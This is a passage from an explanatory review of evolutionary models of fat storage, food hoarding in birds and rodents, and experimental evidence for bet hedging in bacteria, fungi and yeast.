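Even a very small penalty for carrying fat restores a limit on the best reserve, and the limit is not especially high. Because the best reserve depends on the logarithm of the penalty, making the penalty a thousand times smaller raises the reserve only from 3.7 to 10.6 grams. The difference between a small penalty and none therefore matters much more in theory than in its effect on an animal that behaves sensibly.

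At the other extreme, when bk is larger than F, even the first gram raises the risk of predation more than it lowers the risk of starvation, so the best reserve is zero. In the example this happens when each gram adds more than two percentage points to the daily risk of predation. Real animals need some fat to survive, so in practice the best reserve is the least that keeps them alive. Higginson and colleagues found both extremes in their model. With no predation, the animal should keep feeding until its reserves are very high, and with no risk of a food shortage, it should carry as little as it can survive on.

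### Too lean is worse than too fat

Carrying too little fat lowers a bird's chance of survival more than carrying too much by the same amount. In the example, a bird has a 65% chance of surviving the winter with the optimal reserve, 52% with 2 grams less, and 61% with 2 grams more. This is because starvation risk climbs steeply as reserves run out, while predation risk rises by the same small amount with each added gram.

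Higginson and colleagues obtained this asymmetry without assuming it. At every step, their simulated animal either rests in a refuge or forages, with a 40% chance of finding food and a small chance of meeting a predator. Long runs of failure are much rarer than short ones, so as reserves grow, starvation risk drops sharply and then flattens. The best rule is to forage when reserves are at or below a threshold (19 units with their standard values) and rest above it. The asymmetry persisted when they modelled famines explicitly. They infer that natural selection acts only weakly against being somewhat too fat, and that very rewarding food might easily override whatever holds weight down.

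An animal following a threshold of this kind maintains a target level of fat and stops eating when it has too much. Some animals may need two thresholds. If switching between feeding and resting is itself dangerous, as when the refuge is some distance from the food, the animal should start feeding when its fat falls to the lower threshold and continue until it reaches the higher one.

The biologist John Speakman had already proposed that humans have two body-fat thresholds, a lower one set by starvation and an upper one set by predation. On his account, weapons and fire freed people from predators, and the upper threshold then drifted at random, which would explain why body weights vary so widely. Higginson and colleagues object that starvation and predation are both possible at every weight, so each threshold should respond to both risks. Less predation would then raise both thresholds,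 and the leanest people would become fatter too. According to *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective*, Speakman replied that undigested food and glycogen, a short-term energy store in muscle and liver, can cover brief shortfalls without any change in fat. He also revised his model so that disease, rather than starvation, sets the lower threshold. The objection holds if fat is the only reserve. An animal with glycogen could avoid adjusting its fat to every small change in risk, though the glycogen wouldn't last through a long shortage.

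### The insurance hypothesis

The insurance hypothesis is the claim that animals, including humans, store more fat when access to food is unpredictable. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, took the idea from research on birds and illustrated it with a deliberately simple model. In each period, an individual burns one unit of food and has probability p of finding more. If it finds food, it chooses how much to eat, up to ten units. It is safe from starvation with two units in reserve, has an even chance of starving with one, and dies with none. The risk of death from other causes rises by 1% with each extra unit of weight. The chance of survival therefore drops sharply when reserves fall below two units and declines slowly as they rise above two.

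Nettle and colleagues worked backwards from the last of 100 periods to find the amount of food that gave the best chance of long-term survival at each level of reserves. When food was certain, individuals began eating only once their reserves had dropped to two units. With an 80% chance of food they began at four units, and with a 40% chance at seven. The threshold rises with the risk of going without food, because an individual with guaranteed access to rich food has little reason to store it.

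The steepness of the slope on the fat side determines how strongly reserves respond to unpredictability. When Nettle and colleagues made each unit of weight more dangerous, individuals carried less and also adjusted it less as food became unreliable. The reserve equation helps to show why. Less reliable food means both more frequent shortages and longer ones. If the chance of finding food drops from 80% to 40%, the average run of empty periods, once one has started, lengthens from 1.25 to 2.5. A high carrying cost weakens the response to length first, as these invented figures show:

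| Added daily predation risk per gram | Best reserve | If shortages are twice as frequent | If shortages are twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3.7 g | 4.4 g | 6.0 g |
| 0.2% | 2.3 g | 3.0 g | 3.2 g |
| 0.5% | 1.4 g | 2.1 g | 1.4 g |
| 1% | 0.7 g | 1.4 g | 0 g |
| 4% | 0 g | 0 g | 0 g |

Doubling the frequency of shortages adds 0.7 grams if some reserve was already worth having. Doubling their length adds 2.3 grams in the first row, adds nothing in the third, and removes the reserve in the fourth. If carrying fat is harmful enough, neither change has any effect. An animal that doesn't fatten when its food becomes unreliable may therefore be insensitive to the risk, or it may be responding correctly to the great harm of carrying fat.

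That makes the hypothesis harder to refute, unless researchers independently measure the disadvantage of carrying fat. Nettle and colleagues faced this problem when trying to explain why food insecurity is associated with higher body weight in women but not in men. They suggested that extra weight may have been more of a disadvantage for ancestral men, who travelled further and fought more. But the parameter values that made simulated men unresponsive to food insecurity also made them extremely lean in all conditions, and men's weights have risen as steeply as women's in recent years. They accept that something besides food insecurity must be contributing.

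An animal may also fail to reach its target reserve. When Nettle and colleagues limited how much energy individuals in their model could take in per period, those with unreliable food aimed for large reserves but often couldn't build them. The reliability of food then explained 20% of the variation in actual reserves, compared with 77% when individuals could eat large meals. So a thin animal in an unpredictable environment might be unable to get as fat as it should.

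This reasoning also applies to animals other than birds and to disadvantages of fat other than the risk of predation. Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, include higher energy needs, injuries and, for humans, social stigma among these disadvantages. They also point out that a response that once aided survival may not do so in a modern environment, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that obesity is good for anyone today.

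### When an animal sees a predator

The equation treats the danger from predators as a constant, but an animal learns about it from events, such as a hawk flying past. Small birds shown a model of a predator have sometimes lost weight and sometimes gained it. McNamara, Barta and Houston (2005) argued in *A theoretical investigation of the effect of predators on foraging behaviour* that models with constant predation couldn't explain both responses, and built one with individual encounters. In their model, the best weight can rise or fall after a sighting, depending on the biology of the predator.

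The simple equation shows roughly how that can happen. A predator makes fat more dangerous, which raises b, but it may also keep the bird from feeding, which raises F or k. If a hawk doubles b and changes nothing else, the best reserve in the example drops from 3.7 to 3.0 grams. If it also doubles the frequency of interruptions, the two effects cancel exactly and the best reserve stays at 3.7. If it instead doubles their length along with b, the best reserve rises to 4.6. The prediction that more predators lead to less fat is therefore reliable only when the predators don't disrupt feeding. According to the 2007 review of bird models, whether reserves should go up or down can also depend on whether a change is temporary or permanent.

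### Fat when food is always abundant

The insurance hypothesis attributes fat to uncertainty. McNamara, Houston and Higginson (2015), in *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, showed that rare periods of plenty could also favour a tendency to become very fat, even if famine were never common. The animal in their model has one target weight for normal conditions and another for a glut, such as a tree in fruit. During a glut it can fatten quickly and safely, then rest out of reach of predators until it has burned the surplus and has to forage again. The risk of disease from being very fat rises more and more steeply with weight.

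During a glut, the animal should fatten until its risk of death while resting equals its usual risk when foraging at its normal weight. An extra gram of fat lets it rest for longer, and it burns that gram first, while it is at its heaviest. The gram is therefore worth having if resting at that weight is safer than foraging at the normal weight. With the example values that McNamara and colleagues chose, the target during a glut is about two and a half times the normal target.

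In a house, a zoo or a rich country, the glut never ends. An animal still following the old rule stays at the higher target permanently, even though it no longer has predators to avoid. Its risk of dying from obesity should then roughly equal its ancestors' total risk of dying in normal conditions, which came mostly from predators. It should also defend that weight, neither losing fat nor gaining it indefinitely. Making fat less harmful would not necessarily reduce deaths from obesity. In the same example, halving the harm done by a given amount of fat leaves these deaths almost unchanged, because the animal raises its glut target by about a quarter.

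McNamara and colleagues assume that fat damages health immediately, but the damage accumulates over years. They also acknowledge that hunter-gatherers rarely become obese, which makes it hard to see how selection could have acted on weights that people seldom reached. Nettle and colleagues note that abundant food alone does not easily explain why 33.7% of adults in the United States were obese in 2014 but only 3.3% in Japan, where most people can also get plenty of energy-rich food. McNamara and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how dangerous they unconsciously perceive the world to be, which would give them different target levels of fat. Nettle and colleagues prefer to combine the two accounts, so that insecurity prompts people to store fat and modern food lets them store far more than their ancestors could.

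## Models of when storing food pays

Hidden food doesn't slow a bird down as fat does, and a bird can hide far more than it could carry, but theft, decay and forgetting reduce the supply. Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski, in *A reevaluation of the logic of pilferage effects*, add that a bird can judge fairly accurately how much fat it carries, while its stores are a less certain source of energy. Storing food also takes extra time and energy, because the bird has to hide it and later retrieve it.

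### Who eats the stored food?

Hidden food, unlike body fat, can be stolen. An animal that stores nothing and robs its neighbours avoids the work of hoarding, so thieves might be expected to replace hoarders. Andersson and Krebs analysed this problem with game theory in 1978 and concluded that hoarding can evolve only if a hoarder is substantially more likely than other animals to recover the food it hid. *The history of scatter hoarding studies* (Brodin, 2010) describes their paper as the start of the modern study of hoarding.

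A simple version of the condition compares a hoarder with a member of the same flock that never stores. Suppose that hiding an item costs c and that the item is worth v in winter. The owner recovers it with probability p, and each other bird in the flock gets it with probability q. Both birds can steal equally well from the rest of the flock, so those thefts cancel out. The hoarder's own item brings it pv − c and brings the non-hoarder qv. The hoarder therefore does better only if

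(p − q)v > c

In a flock of five where some bird always finds the stored item, an owner four times as likely to find it as each of the others has a chance p of 0.5, and each other bird has a chance q of 0.125. Storing then benefits the owner if it gives up less than 37.5% of the food's winter value by storing it. If the owner is only twice as likely to find the item, the limit falls to about 17%. With no advantage, p equals q and storing never benefits the owner. *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding* (Zwolak, Clement and colleagues, 2021) reports that in most studies of rodents, owners were only two to four times as likely to recover their stores as other animals were to find them.

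Smulders (1998) disagreed in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, finding that hoarders could spread without memory or any other special means of retrieval. This might happen because a hoarder competes with birds in other flocks as well as its own. In a flock of five, a hoarder with no advantage in finding its stores still gets back a fifth of what it hides. Its four companions each gain as much without working, but birds in other flocks gain nothing. If the hoarder gives up less than a fifth of the food's value by storing it, it does better than most of the population, though worse than its companions.

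High theft rates make the condition for storing food harder to meet in any version of the argument. Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, found published loss rates of 2% to 30% a day. At 2%, about 13% of the items remain after 100 days, and at 30% practically none do. They proposed that animals with overlapping ranges make up for their losses by robbing each other. But an animal that stored nothing could steal just as much, so the food a hoarder recovers from its own stores still has to make up for the time and energy spent storing it. Zwolak and colleagues also point out that, if the proposal is right, animals should put their effort into stealing rather than preventing theft, yet several studies describe animals taking precautions against thieves that seem to require extra time or energy.

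### Working backwards from the end of winter

The inequality gives a stored item a fixed value, but a seed that means little to a well-fed bird at noon may save a starving one at dusk. Dynamic programming handles this by finding the best action for every state the bird could be in. The state usually consists of its fat and its stores, and a model can add the contents of its stomach. The calculation begins at the end of winter, when being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, and moves back one interval at a time. The value of a state is the bird's chance of surviving the winter from there:

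V(now) = the highest, over all possible actions, of [chance of surviving this interval × average V(next)]

Suppose a bird needs two units of fat at dusk to survive the night. It has one unit and one interval left, and foraging brings either two units or nothing, with equal probability. A stored item worth one unit would raise its chance of survival from 50% to 100%, because it could fetch the item instead of foraging. The same item would make no difference to a bird that already has two units. The program uses these values to calculate whether a bird in the previous interval should eat the food it finds or hide it, then works backward in the same way to the start of winter.

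The answer also depends on what the bird is supposed to maximise. Lucas and Walter showed in 1991 that maximising energy gain and maximising survival lead to different caching. If a bird's decisions ignore how close it is to starving, it should cache at a steady rate all day. A bird that maximises survival should concentrate its caching at certain hours. Goulart, Gayen and colleagues (2026), in *Can optimal caching models predict changes in diurnal feeder use patterns*, put the predicted peak at midday, when the bird has recovered from the night but isn't yet carrying its evening fat. (Lucas himself later described it as falling in the first part of the day.)

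*A dynamic model of short-term energy management* (Pravosudov and Lucas, 2001) models a bird weighing 8 to 12 grams during seven-hour winter days at −5°C. Every 20 minutes it can rest, forage and eat, forage and hide the food, or retrieve what it has hidden. Predators attack it only when it is active, and catch it more easily when it is heavy. The model has 100 levels of fat and up to 300 stored items, which gives about 30,000 states to solve for at each of 21 times of day.

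When foraging always brought in the same amount, the bird stored almost nothing. At the standard level of variation it kept about 30 items, and when the variance doubled it kept about 45. The bird got most of its food from ordinary foraging and drew on its stores mainly late in the day, when foraging had failed. Over a 100-day winter, the model's daily death rates imply that about 93 of every 100 hoarders survive, compared with 92 of every 100 birds that can't store food. With twice the variance, the figures are 93 and 91.

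Scarcity had a less regular effect. When the average food supply fell by an eighth, the number of stored items tripled to 93. When it fell by a quarter, the bird rarely found anything to spare, so the number dropped to 11, and the bird had a 19% chance of dying each day. A bird with a small hoard may therefore have either enough food or far too little.

### How long a store has to last

Pravosudov and Lucas express losses as a cache half-life, the time it takes theft and forgetting to remove half of the stored items. At a half-life of 2.5 days, one item in sixteen is left after ten days. The table shows their results and, for each half-life, the implied daily loss and share of items left after ten days.

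| Cache half-life | Left after ten days | Items in store | Items lost per day | Weight at dawn | Deaths per 10,000 birds per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 6% | 0 | 0 | 9.55 g | 8.1 |
| 5 days | 25% | 18 | 2.4 | 9.02 g | 8.0 |
| 10 days | 50% | 28 | 1.8 | 8.74 g | 7.4 |
| 20 days | 71% | 30 | 1.0 | 8.70 g | 7.1 |

They conclude that caching benefits a bird only if the half-life of its stores exceeds 2.5 days. Otherwise, the bird does better to carry extra fat. They tested no half-life between 2.5 and 5 days, so the exact threshold could lie anywhere in that range. The work of replacing lost items helps explain the threshold. With a 2.5-day half-life, a bird that wanted to keep 30 items would have to replace about seven a day, which would take almost 50 minutes of foraging in the open. With a 20-day half-life, it would take about seven minutes.

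The threshold falls within the range of published estimates, so it is hard to apply. A loss of 30% a day means a half-life of about two days, and a loss of 2% a day means about 34 days. The 20-day figure comes from willow tits in Sweden. Some researchers have argued that hidden food lasts only a few days, but the Swedish work suggested that the high theft rates in such studies were an artefact of offering food at feeders. *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers* notes that scatter hoarders are also the most exposed to theft, because animals that keep a single larder can usually guard it.

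In the table, as the half-life gets shorter, the bird has fewer items in store but loses more each day, until it stops storing altogether. Caching effort should therefore be greatest at moderate rates of theft. Lucas and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that varied theft in more detail. When theft is light, a bird can compensate for a small increase by caching more, which leaves less time to rest in a safe refuge. Beyond some point, the bird benefits more from resting than from storing food. If it has no safe refuge, more theft always means less caching.

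Biologists had expected robbed birds to cache less and put on fat, but Carolina chickadees cached more when experimenters removed their seeds. That result prompted the new model, which can explain it. The model could also have explained the opposite result, because its curve rises and then falls, and either response is possible unless we know which side of the peak the birds are on.

Models also differ over what happens to forgotten food. Pravosudov and Lucas treat it as lost, so a longer memory makes caching more valuable. Smulders assumes that it stays in the bird's surroundings, where the bird may come across it again, so memory matters much less. Smulders's assumption may suit the large autumn stores of northern tits. Vinken (2024), in *Energy Management and Foraging Behaviour in Food Hoarding Paridae*, reviews evidence that tits don't reliably remember hiding places for more than about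 30 days.

### Dominant and subordinate birds

In a winter flock, dominant birds can steal food from subordinates, but subordinates usually can't steal from them. *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001) models two birds that each have their own part of the trees, where only the dominant can enter the other's part. In this model, the dominant should begin the winter by feeding in the subordinate's area, before the subordinate has eaten the food there, and save the food in its own area for later.

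If both birds find hidden food equally easily, the subordinate's chance of survival is proportional to

(h₀ + h) exp(−kh)

where h is the number of items it stores, h₀ is the food present in its area anyway, and k is the cost of storing. This is highest when h = 1/k − h₀. The subordinate should thus aim for a fixed total of food, and store one item less for every extra item that its surroundings provide. Surprisingly, the amount of theft doesn't appear in the formula. The dominant takes the same share of stored and natural food, which leaves the subordinate worse off but doesn't change the best amount to store.

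With the model's standard values, a dominant that can find the subordinate's food this easily should store nothing. When owners had a fourfold advantage in finding their own food, the subordinate did best by storing 31,615 items and the dominant by storing 22,943. Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking birds don't store food, and took this as a sign that real hoarders have this advantage.

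If a harsh winter is predictable, the dominant should store almost as much as the subordinate. If the winter turns out worse than expected, it is too late to store more, so the dominant should spend more of its time stealing. Brodin and Lundborg (2003), in *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)*, tested the predictions about storing in a field experiment. Birds stored more as conditions worsened, subordinates stored faster than dominants, and dominants increased their effort by a larger proportion. The model had predicted all three results, so they support it better than if it had been fitted to them afterwards.

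### Boom-and-bust seed crops

Some trees, including beech, produce huge seed crops in certain years and few seeds in between, which is called masting. Zwolak and colleagues modelled its effect on hoarding using figures mostly from European beech and yellow-necked mice. In the model, each mouse eats seeds up to a fixed threshold in autumn and hides the rest. The seeds it eats help it breed immediately, while the hidden seeds help it breed in winter or spring if it is still alive. Only 36% of mice survive each four-month season. The researchers looked for the threshold that no mutant with a different threshold could beat.

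When the same total amount of seed came in fewer, larger crops, the mice evolved to hide a larger share of it, partly because many mice starved between the big crops, which left fewer thieves when the next one arrived. The survivors also had so much to eat that one more seed would hardly have increased their autumn breeding, so they lost little by hiding it. When crop size varied enough, scatter hoarding could evolve even if owners had little advantage over thieves. A larger advantage still led to more hoarding, so Andersson and Krebs's condition is less strict under masting but still matters.

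Hoarding increased when more mice survived the autumn, because more of them lived to use their stores. But it decreased when more survived the winter or summer, because there were then more thieves at the next big crop.

The big crops in this model arrive on a fixed schedule, such as every four years. The model therefore shows that large swings in supply favour hoarding, but not that unpredictable swings do. The mice don't forecast either. They eat a fixed amount and hide the rest, so they should hide a larger share of their seeds in rich years. *Trait‐Mediated Seed Predation and Dispersal Are Regulated by Seed Abundance* reports that animals in China's Qinling Mountains generally did the opposite between 2016 and 2021, caching a smaller share of the seeds of three oak species in richer years. The species are different, and the model is mainly about how hoarding evolves over many crops, but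 the result counts against the mice's fixed rule.

### Why do hoarders fatten early?

In 1990 McNamara, Houston and Krebs published the first dynamic program for a small bird that stores food. It predicted that a hoarder should stay lean for most of the day, even losing weight at first, and then fetch its stores in late afternoon and fatten quickly before dark. Carrying fat is risky, so a bird with dependable stores should delay fattening, while a bird without them should start earlier because it can't count on finding food at dusk.

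Field data showed the reverse, with hoarders putting on relatively more of their fat in the morning than non-hoarders did. In *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, Brodin (2000) tried to reconcile the theory with these data by modelling a northern forest in winter. Brodin tried different changes to the theory, but only the assumption that fat below a certain level didn't make a bird easier to catch produced the observed pattern. Hoarders then fattened up to that level in the morning and switched to hiding food. This result also required that some food was impossible to store, or that retrieving stores brought in less energy than foraging in good weather. Vinken cites a finding that small amounts of fat don't impair take-off in willow tits, which gives the new assumption some independent support.

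Pravosudov and Lucas found that the change was unnecessary. In their model, foraging success varies during the day, and this variation alone makes hoarders fatten early, because a bird that waits until the afternoon may have a run of bad luck and no time to recover. They then made the danger rise almost linearly with weight, so that even a little fat was risky. The birds fattened at the same times of day as before and carried only about 1% less fat. The shape of the danger curve affected the daily pattern only when food was more plentiful and the bird could keep no more than 20 stored items, which was roughly the limit in Brodin's model.

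Pravosudov and Lucas also worked out why the 1990 prediction had failed. The 1990 model assumed that birds retrieve stored food 13 times as fast as they find new food, and that all stores are lost overnight and none during the day. When they put all three assumptions into their own model, the birds lost weight through the day and fattened at the last moment, as in the 1990 prediction. Faster retrieval alone hardly changed their model's pattern of weight gain. With the same losses but retrieval only twice as fast as foraging, the birds stopped storing food. The failed prediction seems to have come from the combination of assumptions, which had little evidence to support it.

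The repair is convincing for early fattening, but less so for the difference between hoarders and non-hoarders that Brodin wanted to explain. In Pravosudov and Lucas's model, both kinds of bird gain weight in much the same way. That agrees with one set of field measurements but not with another, in which willow tits gained fastest in the morning and great tits gained more steadily. Vinken cites laboratory experiments in which marsh tits and coal tits delayed their weight gain, as the 1990 model predicted, but Pravosudov and Lucas re-examined the marsh tit data and found that only one of the four birds had lost weight at midday.

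The dispute shows how easily such models can be adjusted. Researchers had no field measurements of how fast birds gain energy from retrieving stores compared with ordinary foraging. The 1990 model set this ratio at 13, Pravosudov and Lucas set it at about 2, and Brodin used values from 0.2 to 2. Pravosudov and Lucas concede that any of these figures is hard to justify, and judge them partly by whether the resulting predictions match real birds. When so many quantities are unmeasured, a model's match to an already known daily pattern is weak evidence for its assumptions. Predictions that hold when the assumptions change deserve more trust. Both the 1990 and 2001 models predict that hoarders carry less fat than non-hoarders and that birds store more food when foraging is less reliable.

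Even if a model of the best possible plan fits birds' behavior well, the birds may be following simpler rules. Vinken simulated birds that hid food only when they had a surplus and responded to information about their own fat. These birds reproduced the patterns of short-term hoarding and retrieval observed in winter, without any calculation backward from the end of the season.

By 2026, different models had predicted that caching would peak in the morning, at midday or at the end of the day, depending on the risks of starvation and predation. Goulart and colleagues compared these predictions with the behaviour of 50 wild black-capped chickadees in Alberta, which made 124,507 visits to feeders over six weeks in late summer. The birds visited most in the morning and again in mid-afternoon. Those that took more seeds in a day took more at all hours, with the largest relative increase around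 midday, a pattern that no single peak of caching would produce. However, the equipment recorded only visits, not whether a bird ate or hid its seed. Birds also store food in late summer for the coming winter, while the models concern food retrieved within hours or weeks. Individual chickadees differed in when they added visits, possibly because weaker birds avoided the busiest hours. The timing models leave out such competition, since each calculates the best routine for a bird on its own.

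## Laboratory tests of bet hedging

The Alberta chickadees differed in when they made extra visits to the feeders. The search for bet hedging often starts from such differences, which are easy to find but hard to interpret. The variation may be random, since small chemical accidents during growth make even genetically identical individuals differ. It may also reflect cues, if some individuals met slightly different conditions and responded to them. It is bet hedging in the full sense only if selection favoured the genotype because its offspring vary.

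### What counts as evidence

*Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* (Levy, Ziv and Siegal, 2012) lists the conditions for bet hedging on which researchers broadly agree. The individuals must be genetically identical, and their lineages must switch back and forth between states regardless of the current environment. The states must differ in how well they do in different environments. Environmental changes must be so unpredictable that the burden of sensing and responding to them would outweigh the benefit.

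A population can meet all these conditions even if selection never favoured the variation. Old yeast cells, for instance, might make more chaperones, proteins that help other proteins keep their shape, because old cells have more damage to deal with. Those cells would then also survive heat better, so a population of mixed ages would look hedged against heat, although the mixture was only a by-product of ageing. Levy and colleagues therefore reserve the term "adaptive bet hedging" for cases where researchers have shown that selection favoured the variation itself.

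An organism can respond to cues and hedge at the same time, as the desert annuals seem to, and Simons (2014) expects the two abilities to evolve together. They can also share a mechanism. *Experimental and Conceptual Approaches to Studying Bet Hedging in Microorganisms* (2016), a thesis that includes work on an artificial hedging system, reports that active sensing of the environment can itself generate a hedge.

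To sort strong claims from weak ones, Simons (2011), in *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence*, graded the evidence. The six grades, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. a description of a trait that might be a hedge;
2. measurements of how much the relevant part of the environment varies;
3. evidence that genotypes differ in how variable their offspring are, or a genetic mechanism for the variation;
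4. evidence that the variants differ in fitness;
5. an experiment in which hedging raises geometric mean fitness in a changing environment;
6. a match between the amount of variation observed and the amount that theory predicts.

The first grade of evidence is easy to reach. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in a batch culture of Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, for example, suggests hedging as a possible reason algae from a single culture differ in how well they tolerate light. Simons found plausible hedging traits in more than 100 studies covering 16 phyla, but most of the evidence was in the weaker grades. Levy and colleagues counted only four cases that met the strictest criteria.

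### Bacteria that evolved random switching

Reaching the upper grades usually means following lineages through many changes of environment, which is practical with microbes. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) founded twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and moved them between still and shaken broth for 16 rounds. Each round ended when the researchers found a colony with a heritable difference in appearance from the one that had started the round. They began the next round with cells from only that new colony, so the common type left no descendants.

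At first, all the lines met this rule through new mutations. Then two of them produced genotypes whose cells switched at random between having and lacking a capsule, which is a coat of sugar polymers. Cells with capsules tended to form opaque colonies, while cells without them tended to form translucent ones. These two lines could therefore start a round with one kind of colony and quickly produce the other without a new mutation. Both switching genotypes lasted through the seven remaining rounds.

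Each line had a control, which the researchers kept in shaken broth and always restarted from colonies of the ancestral type. No control evolved switching. This comparison is weak by itself, because two switchers arising at random among the 24 lines would both be in the treated group about a quarter of the time. The researchers got better evidence by rerunning the regime on one of the switchers and ignoring the new-looking colonies it produced by switching. New mutants drove it to extinction every time, so its survival in the original experiment must have depended on switching, not on fast growth alone.

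Nine mutations separated this switcher from the original ancestor. The last of them, in the gene *carB*, caused switching when the researchers inserted it into the switcher's immediate ancestor, and reversing it stopped the switching. The same mutation also caused switching in the original ancestor, but it lowered fitness. When the researchers replayed one round of the experiment, switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations founded by the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 founded by the original one. The evolution of switching therefore depended on both the right environment and earlier mutations that made switching less harmful to fitness.

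The regime differed from Cohen's desert in ways that helped the switchers. Every transfer selected for novelty, so change was predictable. Specialists also normally outcompete a hedger while conditions stay the same, but here each round began with a bottleneck that removed competitors. Beaumont and colleagues conclude that without this bottleneck, faster-growing types that didn't switch would have eliminated the switcher. The *carB* mutation also helped its carrier outcompete its immediate ancestor in still broth, which made it common enough for the researchers to find. The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce random switching, but weaker evidence for the theory's central claim that a lineage can gain in the long run by accepting lower average fitness.

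### Fungal spores and the frequency of bad years

Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) later tested that claim directly in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*. They applied Cohen's model of seed dormancy to a mould whose spores can germinate or stay dormant, and let the dormant fraction evolve under five regimes that differed in how often unpredictable "bad years" came.

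Two theories predicted different levels of dormancy. If selection maximises the geometric mean, dormancy should rise in proportion to the frequency of bad years. If it maximises the arithmetic mean, no spores should stay dormant when the probability of a bad year is below one half.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only germinating spores survive a good year, only dormant spores survive a bad year, and one year in five is bad. On average, 80% of spores survive a year in a strain with no dormancy, compared with 68% in a strain with a fifth of its spores dormant. But the strain with no dormancy dies out in the first bad year. Under Kelly's rule for gamblers, the best dormant fraction for long-term growth equals the chance of a bad year, so it is 20% here and would be 40% if two years in five were bad. In both cases, average survival is highest with no dormancy.

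Across 12 genetic lineages and 88 independently evolving samples, the final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years. It rose in samples that started too low and fell in those that started too high. If laboratory conditions had simply favoured dormant or quick-germinating spores for reasons unrelated to risk, every sample would have shifted in the same direction. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to Simons's sixth grade, because the amount of hedging changed as the theory predicted.

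### Slow yeast cells that survive heat

Levy and colleagues studied variation that already existed in baker's yeast. They photographed up to about 100,000 tiny colonies at a time, each growing from genetically identical cells in rich, warm broth, to measure how fast each grew. Depending on the strain, between 1.3% and 10% of the colonies grew at less than half the median rate. Neither crowding nor the loss of working mitochondria, which is common in yeast, explained the slow growth, and harmful mutations were far too rare to account for it.

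Slow-growing cells contained more Tsl1, a protein that helps make trehalose, a sugar thought to protect proteins from stress. The researchers then heated the colonies to 60°C for 70 minutes, which killed most cells. Slow-growing colonies and those with more Tsl1 were more likely to contain a survivor, and survivors produced fast-growing descendants. A cell's chance of survival increased gradually with its Tsl1 level.

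Heat can trigger yeast's defenses, so the researchers also had to rule out a response to the shock. In a separate test, they heated the cells for only two minutes, which probably left no time for such a response, and cells without the *TSL1* gene still died more often. They also sorted cells by their Tsl1 levels and grew new populations from those with the most. These populations had more slow-growing colonies at first, but after about 42 generations their growth rates were indistinguishable from those of unsorted yeast, so the differences between cells were temporary.

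Some of the variation was unexpectedly linked to age, as cells with much Tsl1 tended to have divided many times. Levy and colleagues argue that age could serve as a hedging mechanism as well as chance does, because a growing population always contains cells of different ages, whatever the conditions. But the link with age also makes their own by-product explanation more plausible, since old cells may carry a protectant for reasons unrelated to future heat. They found that the variation can be altered genetically. Deleting certain genes more than quadrupled the number of slow colonies, and deleting others more than halved it. They also showed that the variants differ in fitness, which is Simons's fourth grade of evidence, but they accept that nobody had yet tested whether the variation is an adaptation.

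Bagamery, Justman and colleagues took glucose, yeast's preferred food, away from growing cells and found two subpopulations (*A putative bet hedging strategy buffers budding yeast against environmental instability*, 2020). George, Wingreen and Reddy analysed a similar division between cells that resume growth after a delay and cells that wait for better conditions (*Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, 2025). They calculated that a mixture of the two gives the fastest long-term growth under a wide range of assumptions about the trade-off between growth and delay. The calculation gives experimenters an amount of variation to look for, but it doesn't show yeast evolving towards that amount.

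### Hedging over how much to store

Cells of the soil bacterium *Sinorhizobium meliloti* differ in how much energy they store in a polymer called PHB. The bacterium lives in the roots of legumes and can spend years in the soil between hosts, often with too little food. In *Bet-hedging in starving free-living Sinorhizobium meliloti*, Ratcliff and Denison (2008) starved genetically uniform cells that began with more than half of their dry weight in PHB.

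During the first 18 hours, all the cells used about half their PHB, enough for the population to double. After that, some cells, which the researchers called growers, spent nearly all the rest on further reproduction. The others, called persisters, stopped reproducing and increased their stores by 55% during the rest of the experiment. Growers made up between 35% and 90% of the population. After 16 months without food, 56% of the persisters were still viable, compared with 10% of the growers.

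The split comes from the way the cells divide, with one cell keeping the PHB reserve and the other starting with almost none. After a day of starvation, 14 of 15 daughter cells had little PHB, while the parent cells had large granules of it.

The polymer PHB is a reserve that improves the chances of the cell holding it. The hedge is the mixture of well-stocked and poorly stocked cells, which prepares the lineage for both short and long famines. Ratcliff (2010), in *Resource hoarding facilitates cheating in the legume-rhizobia symbiosis and bet-hedging*, reports that stored PHB can let the bacteria multiply up to threefold. By a rough calculation from that figure, a cell that uses its store to multiply has three descendants if food returns soon, while a persister has one. If the famine lasts 16 months, the three growers leave about 0.3 living cells on average and the persister leaves 0.56.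 The better choice depends on the length of the famine, and because all the cells share that famine, this is the kind of risk that favours diversified hedging.

The bacteria also seem to adjust the mixture. Ratcliff found that they form fewer persisters when there are few competitors, a sign that the famine may be short. Consistent with this, *Resource acquisition and allocation traits in symbiotic rhizobia*, a later study of bacteria from soybean roots, found that a low-density population grew about tenfold during starvation while the share of cells with much PHB fell. At ten times that density, there was little growth or splitting. But some of this could happen without any response to a cue. If the polymer stays with the older cell, each division adds a cell with little of it, so a population that divides more ends up with a smaller share of hoarders.

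Ratcliff's work also shows that bacteria can build up a hoard at their partner's expense. Bacteria in the root can't use the carbon they turn into PHB to fix nitrogen for the plant. Some strains also make rhizobitoxine, a chemical that interferes with one of the plant's hormones. The plant grows less and supports fewer bacteria in each nodule, but the bacteria that make the chemical store much more PHB.

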